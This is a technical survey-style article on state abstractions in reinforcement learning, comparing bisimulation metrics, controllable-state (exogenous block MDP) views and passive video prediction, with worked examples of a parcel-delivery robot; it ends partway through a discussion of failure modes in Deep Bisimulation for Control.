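# Control-relevant state abstractions: bisimulation, controllable latent states and passive prediction

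## State abstractions and the two ways of learning them

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. An agent that sees through a camera receives images of many thousands of pixels, and most differences between images don't affect what it should do next. A state abstraction maps several observations to the same representation, so that the agent treats them alike. Two principles for choosing an abstraction dominate the research. Bisimulation methods keep the differences that affect present or future reward, while controllable-state methods keep whatever the agent's actions can influence. A rival view, passive prediction, is that neither principle is necessary because a model trained to predict how videos continue, without action labels, learns a good enough abstraction anyway.

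*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) illustrates the problem with a self-driving car in a busy city. The car has to account for pedestrians, other vehicles and traffic lights, but its sensors also pick up details it can ignore, such as the colour of the buildings and the type of roadside trees. Including too much in the representation slows learning, while including too little prevents the agent from finding the best behaviour.

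A simpler case is a robot that delivers parcels along a pavement. Four things in its camera image change over time. The robot controls its own position with its motors, and it earns reward by reaching the customer. It also controls an indicator lamp on its lid, which turns on and off without affecting the delivery. A traffic light at a crossing changes regardless of what the robot does, but the robot is penalised for driving across on red. Clouds drift past and don't affect the delivery.

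*Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced this way of sorting things into four groups, by whether the agent can control them and whether they are relevant to reward. In its example, a person opens a curtain to let in sunlight. The curtain is controllable and relevant, the bird it startles is controllable and irrelevant, the weather is uncontrollable and relevant, and a distant plane is uncontrollable and irrelevant.

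### Markov decision processes

The standard model of the robot's problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier history doesn't help predict what comes next.

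A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions: for each state it gives a probability for every action. The agent wants a policy with a high return, which is the sum of its future rewards with later ones counted for less:

$$G_t=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{t+k}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. The value $V^\pi(s)$ of a state is the expected return from that state under policy $\pi$, and the action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. An optimal policy has the highest value in every state, and $Q^*$ denotes its action values.

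The robot receives only images and has no list of states. It therefore needs an encoder $\phi$, a learned function (usually a neural network) that turns each image into a short list of numbers. The policy chooses actions using only those numbers, so if the encoder gives two images the same numbers, the policy cannot respond to them differently.

### Finer and coarser abstractions

Abstractions of the same states can stand in an order. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, define it as follows: $\phi_1$ is finer than $\phi_2$, and $\phi_2$ coarser than $\phi_1$, if

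$$\phi_1(s)=\phi_1(s')\ \Rightarrow\ \phi_2(s)=\phi_2(s')\quad\text{for all } s,s'.$$

The coarser map merges everything the finer map merges. An encoder that keeps the robot's position and the traffic light is finer than one that keeps only the position. The order is partial, because some encoders can't be ranked this way. If one keeps position and light and another keeps position and lamp, neither is finer, since each makes a distinction the other lacks. The reward principle and the control principle are related in roughly this way.

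Merging states can lead to worse plans. To plan with merged states, the agent must give each group a single reward and a single set of transition probabilities, which Vereecken and colleagues construct as weighted averages over the group's members. Suppose that the robot gains 1 point for crossing on green and loses 10 for crossing on red, and that the light is red half the time. If the encoder drops the light and the weights are equal, crossing is worth $0.5\cdot 1+0.5\cdot(-10)=-4.5$ points. A planner using this average will never have the robot cross, even though it could gain the point by waiting for green.

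An abstraction can also lose the Markov property. In a five-state example from the same paper, two actions lead from the start to two different states, which the abstraction merges. The same next action then leads to different states, with a reward of 0 or 1, depending on which of the two merged states the agent is in. An agent that sees only the merged state must remember its previous action to predict what happens next.

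Which mergers are safe? Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, answered with a chain of five abstractions, ordered by how much each preserves. The same three researchers summarise the chain in a later paper, Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. From finest to coarsest:

- $\phi_{\text{model}}$ preserves the one-step model: merged states give the same reward and lead to the same groups with the same probabilities, for every action. Bisimulation belongs here.
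- $\phi_{Q^\pi}$ preserves the action values of all policies.
- $\phi_{Q^*}$ preserves the optimal action values.
- $\phi_{a^*}$ preserves the optimal action and its value.
- $\phi_{\pi^*}$ preserves only the optimal action.

Ten metres before the crossing, the robot should drive forward whether the light is red or green, so $\phi_{\pi^*}$ may merge states that differ only in the light's colour. $\phi_{Q^*}$ must keep them separate if a red light now makes the robot more likely to wait at the kerb, because waiting delays the delivery and a later delivery is worth less.

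Walsh and colleagues report that planning with any of the first four abstractions yields a policy that is also optimal in the original MDP, while planning with the coarsest, $\phi_{\pi^*}$, can yield a worse one. $\phi_{\pi^*}$ preserves the optimal action but discards the differences in value that an agent needs to find that action. Learning from experience is slightly more demanding. Q-learning, which updates estimates of $Q^*$ after every step, converges to an optimal policy with the first three. With $\phi_{a^*}$, it may fail to converge unless the policy that collects the data stays fixed, though its preferred actions are optimal either way. With $\phi_{\pi^*}$, it can settle on a suboptimal policy.

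Each state in their grid world consists of two coordinates, a colour and a counter. Preserving $Q^*$ required the coordinates and the colour, because the reward for the action that changes the colour depends on the current colour. Preserving only the best action and its value required just the two coordinates. Preserving the best action alone required one coordinate, but planning with that coordinate gave a suboptimal policy. If colour and counter each take $d$ values, the number of states grows with $d^2$ without abstraction, with $d$ under $\phi_{Q^*}$, and not at all under the two coarser maps.

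### Block MDPs and the exogenous state

The chain presupposes states, and a camera delivers images. The block MDP connects the two. Behind each image $x$ there is a latent state $z$, which the agent never sees directly, and an emission function $q(x\mid z)$ that generates the image from it. The defining assumption is that emissions are disjoint: no image can come from two different latent states,

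$$\operatorname{supp} q(\cdot\mid z_1)\cap \operatorname{supp} q(\cdot\mid z_2)=\emptyset\quad\text{whenever } z_1\neq z_2 .$$

A single image then determines the latent state, in principle, so a perfect encoder exists, although the agent isn't given it. The assumption would fail if a parked van blocked the view of the traffic light.

In a block MDP the clouds are as much a part of $z$ as the robot's position. Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2022), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, introduced the exogenous block MDP, or Ex-BMDP, to separate them. The latent state splits into an endogenous state $s$ and an exogenous state $\xi$, so that $z=(s,\xi)$. The two start independently and evolve separately:

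$$p(s',\xi'\mid s,\xi,a)=p(s'\mid s,a)\,p(\xi'\mid \xi).$$

The agent's action does not appear in the second factor, and $\xi$ does not appear in the first. Efroni and colleagues give the example of an agent walking past a pond in a park, where ducks, ripples and changing sunlight fill the image. These are harder to remove than camera noise because they have their own dynamics. A duck on the left of one frame is still near the left in the next. They also multiply the number of latent states, so 100 positions and 1,000 arrangements of ducks give 100,000 states. Efroni and colleagues wanted a learner whose need for data grows with the number of positions, not the number of latent states.

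They formally define the reward as a function of the whole image, $R(x,a)$, but assume in their prose that the exogenous state has no effect on the task. Later work put this assumption into the mathematics by writing the reward as $R(s,a)$, as in *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Saran and colleagues, 2024) and *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025).

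Anyone who models the robot's problem as an Ex-BMDP must put the traffic light in $s$, even though no action changes it and it is therefore exogenous in the ordinary sense. This is because the penalty depends on the light, and a reward of the form $R(s,a)$ cannot depend on $\xi$. The equations allow this, since they forbid actions from influencing $\xi$ but don't require every part of $s$ to respond to an action. The lamp must also be in $s$, because the robot switches it. So $s$ contains the position, lamp and light, and $\xi$ contains the clouds. Luo and colleagues call $s$ the task-relevant state, which isn't quite right because the lamp has no effect on reward. Other work calls it the controllable state, but the robot can't control the light, so that name doesn't quite fit either.

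Not everything that affects reward needs this treatment. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent can ignore an uncontrollable factor if it only adds to the reward. Suppose the robot has a solar panel and earns a small bonus for every sunny minute. The reward is then $R_1(s,a)+R_2(\xi)$, and the expected return of any policy splits into

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R_1(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R_2(\xi_t)\Big].$$

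The second term is the same for every policy, so it cannot change which policy is best. The clouds now affect how much reward the robot gets but not which actions are best, so of the five abstractions in the chain, only $\phi_{\pi^*}$ can omit them. The traffic light's effect on reward, by contrast, depends on whether the robot is driving across at the time.

Exogenous state is not always safe to discard, because in some problems it affects the controllable state, a case the Ex-BMDP rules out. Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, study a reservoir whose level tomorrow equals its level today plus the natural inflow minus the water released. The operator can't influence the rain but should take it into account, as a small investor should with share prices. The paper assumes that the agent already knows how its own actions work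 and has to learn only the uncontrollable process. The leading term of its regret, the total reward lost while learning, then grows with the size of the exogenous state space and only logarithmically with the size of the controllable one.

### What each view keeps

For the robot, the views come apart as follows.

| Feature | Reward view | Control view | Passive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position (controllable, relevant) | keeps | keeps | probably keeps, since it changes gradually |
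| Indicator lamp (controllable, irrelevant) | drops | keeps | keeps if it follows a pattern |
| Traffic light (uncontrollable, relevant) | keeps | drops | keeps if its changes are predictable |
| Clouds (uncontrollable, irrelevant) | drops | drops | probably keeps, since they drift slowly |

The first two columns follow from the definitions. The third is a matter of degree, because predictive methods do not select features by their relevance to control or reward. Wang and colleagues note that people moving in the background help predict later frames, so predictive methods may keep them. A model that must reconstruct the whole image keeps all four features.

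Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, identifies the traffic-light cell as the hard case. Control-based methods need not keep a feature that the agent cannot affect, and self-prediction (predicting the encoder's own next representation) need not keep one that is unpredictable. Only reward distinguishes such a feature from an irrelevant one, such as a cloud. The argument depends on the feature being unpredictable. In Pendharkar's main experiments, a coin flip sets its value at each step, but a real traffic light keeps its colour for many frames.

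Recent systems build the same categories into their design. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) divides the representation of each video frame into four groups. Only the two controllable groups receive the agent's action as an input, and a reward predictor reads only the two reward-relevant groups. *CF-JEPA* (2026) describes a model with a controllable part and an uncontrollable part. Its controller uses only the controllable part, so the same design in the robot would ignore the traffic light, which the robot can't control.

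### Three kinds of data

These two systems also differ in the recordings they learn from. *CF-JEPA* uses video with actions but no rewards, $(x_1,a_1,x_2,a_2,\dots)$. Jha and colleagues use video with actions and rewards, $(x_1,a_1,r_1,x_2,a_2,r_2,\dots)$. Passive prediction uses only video, $(x_1,x_2,\dots)$. Misra and colleagues stress that video is plentiful, especially for games and software, while recordings with action labels are comparatively scarce and expensive.

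What a learner can find out depends on whether it has only video or also has the robot's commands or rewards. Suppose a video shows the robot's lamp blinking once a second. The frames would be identical whether the robot or a timer was switching it. A log of the robot's commands would show which it was, provided the commands vary enough. If the robot always stops at red traffic lights, its actions correlate with the light, and a model trained to infer actions from images can then learn to represent the light even though the robot has no influence on it. Rewards show that the lamp is irrelevant and the traffic light is relevant, but only after the robot has received some. As Efroni and colleagues observe, bisimulation merges all states into one where reward is the same everywhere. It therefore can't help an agent find its first reward.

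Whether the abstractions must differ therefore involves two questions. One is whether one abstraction has to make a distinction that another has to erase. In the robot example, the lamp and the light create such distinctions. If both were removed, leaving only position and clouds, the reward and control abstractions would keep the same features.

The other question is how much data, and what kind, a learner needs to reach a given abstraction. The answer can differ even when the two principles agree on what to keep. If the image contains only position and clouds, position is the right thing to keep under either principle, yet Misra and colleagues prove that when exogenous noise is present, learning from video alone can take exponentially more data than learning from video with actions.

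## The view that an abstraction should keep what affects reward

Bisimulation comes from process theory, the part of computer science that studies when two machines behave alike. One way to compare machines, described in *Domain Theory, Testing and Simulation for Labelled Markov Processes* (van Breugel, Mislove and colleagues, 2005), is to treat each as a black box with buttons. A tester presses the buttons and observes the response. Two machines count as equivalent if no test can tell them apart.

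Larsen and Skou extended the idea in 1991 to boxes that respond at random. They called a grouping of a box's states a bisimulation if, for every button, any two states in the same group have the same probability of moving into each group. Van Breugel and colleagues later showed that two states are bisimilar exactly when they have the same probability of passing each test of a fairly simple kind, a branching sequence of button presses.

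In this theory, the tester tells boxes apart by observing whether they accept or refuse a button. Van Breugel and colleagues note that if boxes never refused, all of them would be bisimilar. In a Markov decision process, the tester observes reward instead.

### The relation

Givan, Dean and Greig (2003) carried the definition over to MDPs. A relation that sorts states into groups is a bisimulation relation if any two states $s$ and $t$ in the same group satisfy, for every action $a$ and every group $C$,

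$$R(s,a)=R(t,a)\quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{s'\in C}P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{s'\in C}P(s'\mid t,a).$$

Putting each state in its own group always satisfies this condition, so the interesting grouping is the coarsest one that satisfies it. Two states are bisimilar if that grouping puts them in the same group.

The definition looks circular because it uses the groups to define themselves. An algorithm avoids this by starting with all states in one group and splitting it in rounds. For the delivery robot, the first round separates states with different rewards, so the light's colour matters at the crossing. The second round separates states with different chances of entering those groups, so the colour also matters one step before the crossing. Later rounds extend the distinction to earlier steps, until no group splits. No round separates states that differ only in the lamp or the clouds. The algorithm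 takes on the order of $|A||S|^3$ operations.

That clouds drop out doesn't depend on their being random. In an Ex-BMDP with reward $R(s,a)$, group together all latent states that share the same $s$, whatever their $\xi$. Their rewards agree, and the probability of entering the group of $s'$ is

$$\sum_{\xi'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,p(\xi'\mid\xi)=p(s'\mid s,a),$$

which doesn't involve $\xi$. The grouping is therefore a bisimulation relation, however slowly the clouds drift and however predictable they are. A supporter of bisimulation would point to this first, as an advantage over passive prediction.

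The same supporter would add that the abstraction loses nothing needed for the task. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, gave an algorithm for finding the coarsest partition of this kind and showed that the resulting smaller MDP can be solved in place of the original. Any policy that treats bisimilar states alike earns the same return in both MDPs.

### From a relation to a distance

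Exact equality is fragile. Suppose two states lead to the same reward, one with probability 0.500 and the other with probability 0.501. They aren't bisimilar, though for any practical purpose they are the same. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the probabilities in a model usually come from experiments or rough estimates, so a small error can break up a group that ought to stay together. They replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance. With rewards left unscaled, it satisfies

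$$d(s,t)=\max_{a}\Big[\,|R(s,a)-R(t,a)|+\gamma\,W(d)\big(P(s,a),P(t,a)\big)\Big].$$

Here $P(s,a)$ is the distribution over next states. The distance between two states is large if some action earns different immediate rewards in the two states or leads to next states that are far apart. It is zero exactly when the states are bisimilar.

$W(d)$ is the Wasserstein distance, which Ferns and colleagues call the Kantorovich metric. It measures the cost of turning one distribution into another. Imagine the first distribution as a pile of sand and the second as a hole of the same volume. A plan $\lambda(u,v)$ gives the amount of sand to move from $u$ to $v$, each unit costs $d(u,v)$ to move, and $W$ is the cost of the cheapest plan:

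$$W(d)(P,Q)=\min_{\lambda}\sum_{u,v}\lambda(u,v)\,d(u,v),\qquad \sum_v\lambda(u,v)=P(u),\quad \sum_u\lambda(u,v)=Q(v).$$

If an action leads to the kerb with probability 0.7 from one state and 0.6 from another, and otherwise to the middle of the road, then matching the two distributions requires moving 0.1 of the probability between the kerb and the middle of the road. If those two places are 10 apart, $W = 0.1 \times 10 = 1$.

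Total variation, a simpler measure than the Wasserstein distance, counts how much probability has to move between two distributions but ignores how far. Ferns and colleagues compared state distances based on each measure in a 5-by-5 grid world with $\gamma=0.9$. They merged states whose distance fell below a tolerance, then raised the tolerance. The number of groups shrank gradually with the Wasserstein version. With the total variation version, the states went abruptly from almost no merging to a single group, although that version took 100 to 10,000 times less time to compute.

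### Why the distance exists and bounds the value

The distance appears on both sides of its own equation, so it isn't obvious that a solution exists or that there is only one. Write $F(d)$ for the right-hand side, as an operator that takes one candidate distance and returns another. Suppose two candidates $d$ and $d'$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for any pair of states. The cheapest plan under $d'$ moves one unit of sand in total, so its cost under $d$ is at most $\varepsilon$ higher. $W(d)$ and $W(d')$ therefore differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and after multiplying by $\gamma$ and taking the maximum over actions,

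$$\|F(d)-F(d')\|_\infty\le\gamma\,\|d-d'\|_\infty .$$

An operator that shrinks all gaps by a fixed factor below 1 is a contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, it has exactly one fixed point, and applying it repeatedly converges to that point from any start. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (Ferns and colleagues, 2005) proves this for continuous state spaces too, under mild continuity assumptions. After $n$ rounds, the remaining error is at most $\frac{\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$ times the change made in the first round.

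The main reason to care about this distance is that it limits how much optimal values can differ:

$$|V^*(s)-V^*(t)|\le d(s,t).$$

The proof runs two calculations side by side. Start with $V_0=0$ and $d_0=0$. At each round, update the values by $V_{n+1}(s)=\max_a[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_uP(u\mid s,a)V_n(u)]$, which converges to $V^*$, and update the distance by $d_{n+1}=F(d_n)$. Suppose that after $n$ rounds $|V_n(u)-V_n(v)|\le d_n(u,v)$ for all pairs, as is trivially true at the start. For any action, let $\lambda$ be the cheapest plan between the two next-state distributions. Then

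$$\sum_uP(u\mid s,a)V_n(u)-\sum_vP(v\mid t,a)V_n(v)=\sum_{u,v}\lambda(u,v)\big[V_n(u)-V_n(v)\big]\le W(d_n)\big(P(s,a),P(t,a)\big).$$

Swapping $s$ and $t$ gives the same bound in the other direction. Adding the difference in immediate reward gives a total that is at most the bracketed expression in the definition of the distance. Two maxima over the same actions can't differ by more than the largest difference for a single action, so $|V_{n+1}(s)-V_{n+1}(t)|\le d_{n+1}(s,t)$. The bound therefore holds after every round and in the limit.

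The metric also bounds the error from merging states that are only approximately equivalent. Ferns and colleagues show that if every state lies within $\varepsilon$ of the state that seeded its group, the optimal value of a group in the smaller MDP differs from that of any of its members in the original by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the bound is 1 point.

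### Two locations and a cloud

As an example of how the distance works, suppose a robot is in one of two locations and can stay or switch. Each step in the second location gives a reward of 1, each step in the first gives 0, and $\gamma=0.9$. At every step, a cloud is overhead with probability 1/2, independently of everything else.

Take two states with the same location and different clouds. Their rewards agree under both actions, and so do their distributions over next states, so the distance is 0 in every round. Now take two states in different locations. The rewards differ by 1. If both robots stay, they are still in different locations, and if both switch, they have merely traded places. Either way the next states are as far apart as the current ones, and the clouds add nothing because a plan can match them up for free. The iterates are

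$$d_1=1,\quad d_2=1+0.9\cdot1=1.9,\quad d_3=1+0.9\cdot1.9=2.71,\quad\dots,\quad d_n=10\,(1-0.9^n),$$

which converge to 10. Coming within 1% takes 44 rounds. The abstraction keeps the location and drops the cloud, as it should.

The optimal values are closer together than this. A robot in the second location stays there and earns $1/(1-0.9)=10$. A robot in the first earns nothing for one step while it switches to the second, then does the same, for a value of $0.9\cdot10=9$. The bound of 10 therefore holds, but it is ten times the actual gap of 1. The bound gets looser as $\gamma$ grows, because the distance is $1/(1-\gamma)$ while the gap is always 1. At $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is 100 times the gap.

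The slack comes from the requirement that both robots take the same action. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) describes the distance as a game. A challenger picks an action to expose a difference between two states. A matcher must answer with the same action in the other state, but may choose how to pair up the random outcomes. The challenger collects the difference in reward, and play continues from the new pair of states. The distance is the discounted total that the challenger collects when both play well. In the example, the challenger collects 1 per step forever because the matcher cannot bring the two robots together.

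Random disturbances would help the matcher. Suppose that one time in ten, the robot ends up in the second location whatever it does. A result by Zurek and colleagues then implies that the distance is at most $1/0.1=10$, even with no discounting.

A variant called the lax bisimulation metric, due to Taylor, Precup and Panangaden, lets the matcher answer with any action. When the challenger stays in one location, the matcher switches in the other, and after one step the robots are together. The lax distance is 1, which equals the gap in value. However, two states can be close under this metric even if the right action differs between them. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) gives an example of two states that have the same optimal value but need different actions to reach it. Their ordinary distance can be arbitrarily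 large, while their lax distance is 0. An agent that merges them needs a second map to translate actions from one state to the other, because a policy based only on the merged state can't choose correctly in both.

### Comparing states under one policy

Castro's own remedy is to stop considering every action. The ordinary distance takes a maximum over all actions, including ones that no sensible agent would choose. If the agent follows a policy $\pi$, one can average instead. Let $R^\pi(s)$ be the expected reward in $s$ under the policy's action probabilities, and $P^\pi(s)$ the resulting distribution over next states. The on-policy bisimulation metric satisfies

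$$d^\pi(s,t)=|R^\pi(s)-R^\pi(t)|+\gamma\,W(d^\pi)\big(P^\pi(s),P^\pi(t)\big).$$

Almost the same proof as for the value bound shows that $|V^\pi(s)-V^\pi(t)|\le d^\pi(s,t)$. In the two-location example, the optimal policy brings both robots to the second location after one step, so the on-policy distance is 1 and the bound is exact.

Averaging also makes the distance easier to estimate, since an agent can use the transitions it collects under its current policy. According to *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), this makes the approach practical for agents that learn from images.

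But averaging can erase exactly the distinction that a good policy relies on. Suppose that a light is red or green at random, independently at each step, and the robot earns 1 for waiting on red or going on green, and 0 otherwise. The next light doesn't depend on the current one or on the action, so the next-state distributions always agree and only immediate reward counts. Under the ordinary metric, "wait" pays 1 on red and 0 on green, and the two lights are 1 apart. The on-policy distance depends on how well the policy does under each light:

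| Policy | Mean reward on red | Mean reward on green | On-policy distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Uniformly random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always wait | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right 90% of the time on red, 60% on green | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The distance measures how unevenly the policy performs, not whether the lights require different actions. For an agent that starts training by acting at random and finishes by acting optimally, the distance is 0 at both the start and the end. If its encoder merges the lights, the agent can earn at most 0.5 per step on average, which gives a discounted return of 5 instead of 10 at $\gamma=0.9$.

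None of this contradicts Castro's theorem. The optimal policy has the same value under both lights, as a distance of 0 implies, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent that merges the lights can still carry out that policy. The lax distance between the lights is also 0, because waiting on red matches going on green. Of the three versions, only the ordinary metric keeps the lights separate, because it takes a pessimistic maximum over actions. That same maximum makes it loose in the other example.

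### Dependence on one reward function

A more basic objection concerns all three versions. Every difference they register has to begin as a difference in reward. Liang and colleagues cite a bound on the largest on-policy distance between any two states, which with unscaled rewards reads

$$\max_{s,t}d^\pi(s,t)\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\max_{s,t}|R^\pi(s)-R^\pi(t)| .$$

If the policy earns the same reward everywhere, the distance between any two states is zero and the agent has no basis for telling them apart. The ordinary metric also makes every distance zero when reward doesn't vary at all, as Efroni and colleagues observed of bisimulation.

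Rare rewards are nearly as troublesome. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that two states can't lead to different rewards in the next 50 steps, whatever the agent does. With $\gamma=0.9$, their distance is at most $0.9^{50}\cdot10\approx0.05$, out of a maximum of 10. An engineer who merges states less than 0.1 apart would merge these two, even if only one of them leads to the goal.

An abstraction that keeps only what affects reward can also fail when the task changes. One built for deliveries merges states that differ only in the lamp on the robot's lid. If the owner later wants the robot to signal with the lamp, the robot has to learn a new abstraction from its images.

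Supporters of this view see the dependence on reward as the purpose of the method. Every difference between states matters to some reward function, even whether the agent is standing under a particular cloud, so an abstraction that has to serve all reward functions can't merge any states. The designer therefore has to specify the agent's task before any detail counts as irrelevant. This argument is persuasive for an agent with one fixed task and frequent rewards. It is little help to an agent that is still looking for its first reward, because that agent needs a usable representation before it has the information that would define one.

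Some researchers therefore change the basis for comparing states. Liang and colleagues substitute predicted rewards, whose built-in randomness keeps distances above zero and so keeps the states from all collapsing together. But where there has been no reward, the randomness doesn't distinguish relevant features from irrelevant ones. Others use families of reward functions, or drop reward and compare something else.

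### Strictness

Process theorists have objected that bisimulation draws distinctions no tester could notice, and Kwiatkowska and Norman proposed a coarser equivalence based on the probability of passing tests. For example, suppose two machines each toss a coin, and pressing a button pays 1 on heads and 0 on tails. One machine tosses the coin and shows the result before the button press, while the other tosses it afterwards. Pressing the button earns 0.5 on average in both, but the machines aren't bisimilar, because only the first passes through a state in which the outcome is settled before the button press.

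The distinction is useless to an agent with only one button, but it becomes valuable if there is a second button that always pays 0.6. With the first machine, the agent can press the original button after heads and the new one after tails, for an average of 0.8, while with the second machine the best it can get is 0.6. This partly justifies the strictness in decision problems, where an agent can usually act on what it has just seen. However, bisimulation often keeps more than a particular task requires, as expected from its place at the fine end of Li and colleagues' chain.

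Another way to relax the requirement is to merge states that are similar rather than equal. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* shows that, for several kinds of abstraction, this keeps the loss in performance within polynomial bounds. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finding the smallest MDP equivalent to a given one up to a tolerance is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient algorithm that always succeeds. They gave an algorithm that finds approximate solutions. They also showed that exact equivalence is easier, since an efficient algorithm can decide it.

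### The cost of computing the distance

The straightforward method applies $F$ over and over. Each round solves a transport problem for every action and every pair of states, and the total comes to about

$$|A|\,|S|^4\log|S|\,\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\gamma}$$

operations for accuracy $\delta$. With 1,000 states, a single round takes about 7 trillion operations per action. For years this kept the metric confined to small examples.

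*Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (Calo, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) studies Markov chains, meaning systems with no actions or with one fixed policy. It shows that the bisimulation metric is itself a transport distance, between entire futures instead of single next states. Each allowed way of pairing the random futures of two states gives a total discounted difference in reward, and the distance is the smallest such total. A pairing is allowed only if neither chain's next state depends on what the other will do later. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this restriction as the structure that ordinary pairings of trajectories lack.

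In this form, the distance is the solution of a single linear program, so there is no need to solve a complete transport problem for every pair of states in every round. Calo and colleagues' algorithm, Sinkhorn Value Iteration, gradually improves all the pairings while updating the distances. It converged quickly in their experiments, even when they used a single update for an inner calculation that their theory requires to be exact. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker. For two chains of 30 states each, with rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma=0.9$ and distances rescaled to run from 0 to 1, their formula guarantees an error below 0.01 only after about 22 billion iterations.

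That algorithm needs to know the transition probabilities. A follow-up, *Distances for Markov chains from sample streams* (Calo, Jonsson and colleagues, 2025), instead estimates the distance from sampled trajectories, again with guarantees. Large chains remain a problem. *Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics* (2026), which uses the distance to fit small Markov chains to larger ones, reports that memory grows with the square of the product of the two chains' state counts. Its implementation handles at most a few hundred states. Two chains of 300 states already require storing 8.1 billion numbers, or about 65 gigabytes in double precision.

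These methods avoid the maximum over actions, so they compute the on-policy distance for an agent and share its blind spot. The ordinary and lax versions can be computed faster by solving the game. Zurek and colleagues did this with strategy iteration, a standard technique that repeatedly improves one player's strategy against the other's best reply. On ten randomly generated MDPs with $\gamma=0.99$, it converged in far fewer rounds than repeated application of $F$ and solved fewer transport problems. Strategy iteration still requires a list of all pairs of states. A robot with a camera has no such list and may never see the same image twice, so methods for visual agents train neural networks to approximate the distance.

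## How well learned bisimulation metrics work

Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC) is the best-known way to train an encoder on a bisimulation metric. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) introduced it for agents that learn from images. DBC trains the encoder so that the distance between the representations of two images matches their on-policy bisimulation distance.

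### Deep Bisimulation for Control

Training repeats these steps:

1. The agent acts and saves each image, action, reward and next image in a replay buffer, a store of past experience.
2. DBC draws a batch of these records and pairs each one with another at random.
3. For each pair, the encoder computes the representations $z_i$ and $z_j$, and DBC takes the difference between the two recorded rewards.
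4. A second network, the dynamics model, predicts the next representation from the current one and the recorded action. Its prediction is a Gaussian distribution with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each coordinate.
5. DBC adds the reward difference to the discounted distance between the two predictions. It then adjusts the encoder to bring the distance between $z_i$ and $z_j$ closer to that sum.

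The encoder's loss is the squared mismatch:

$$J=\Big(\|z_i-z_j\|_1-|r_i-r_j|-\gamma\,W_2(\hat P_i,\hat P_j)\Big)^2,\qquad W_2(\hat P_i,\hat P_j)=\sqrt{\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|_2^2+\|\sigma_i-\sigma_j\|_2^2}.$$

$W_2$ is a version of the Wasserstein distance that squares the length of each move. For Gaussians it has this simple formula, so we can compute it without solving a transport problem.

Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and two images have the representations $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which are 3 apart in $\ell_1$ distance. Their rewards are 1 and 0, and the predicted next representations have equal spread and means 2 apart. The target distance is $1+0.9\cdot2=2.8$, so the encoder moves the two representations slightly closer together. If two images differ only in their clouds and the robot took the same action in both, the rewards are equal, and the target distance is 0 once the predictions match too.

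DBC trains its encoder with signals from the metric loss, the agent's value estimates and the dynamics model, so it's hard to tell which of them is responsible when DBC works.

Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on nine tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which simulated robots learn to walk, balance or spin objects. On plain backgrounds, a method that reconstructs images generally did best. When coloured circles drifted behind the robot, DBC's returns held steady while those of the other methods began to fall. With natural videos in the background, DBC did substantially better than the alternatives. An encoder trained on a walking task also helped new agents learn to stand and run. Zhang and colleagues expect such transfer when the new reward depends on features that already mattered to the old one, so an encoder for walking wouldn't help a robot pick up objects.

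In a driving simulator, DBC covered 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for soft actor-critic (SAC), the reinforcement-learning algorithm it builds on. DeepMDP, which trains its encoder to predict rewards and its own next representation, covered 107 metres but had milder crashes. These were strong results in 2020, but the tests with video backgrounds didn't include plain SAC, so they didn't measure how much DBC added to it.

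### Exploding and collapsing representations

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, found two ways DBC can fail. In the first, the representations move apart without limit. DBC's target includes a distance between predictions, and a network can predict representations that don't correspond to any real image. If the predictions are always 20% farther apart than the current representations, then with $\gamma=0.9$ each round multiplies distances by at least $0.9\cdot1.2=1.08$, so after 100 rounds the distances are more than 2,000 times as large.

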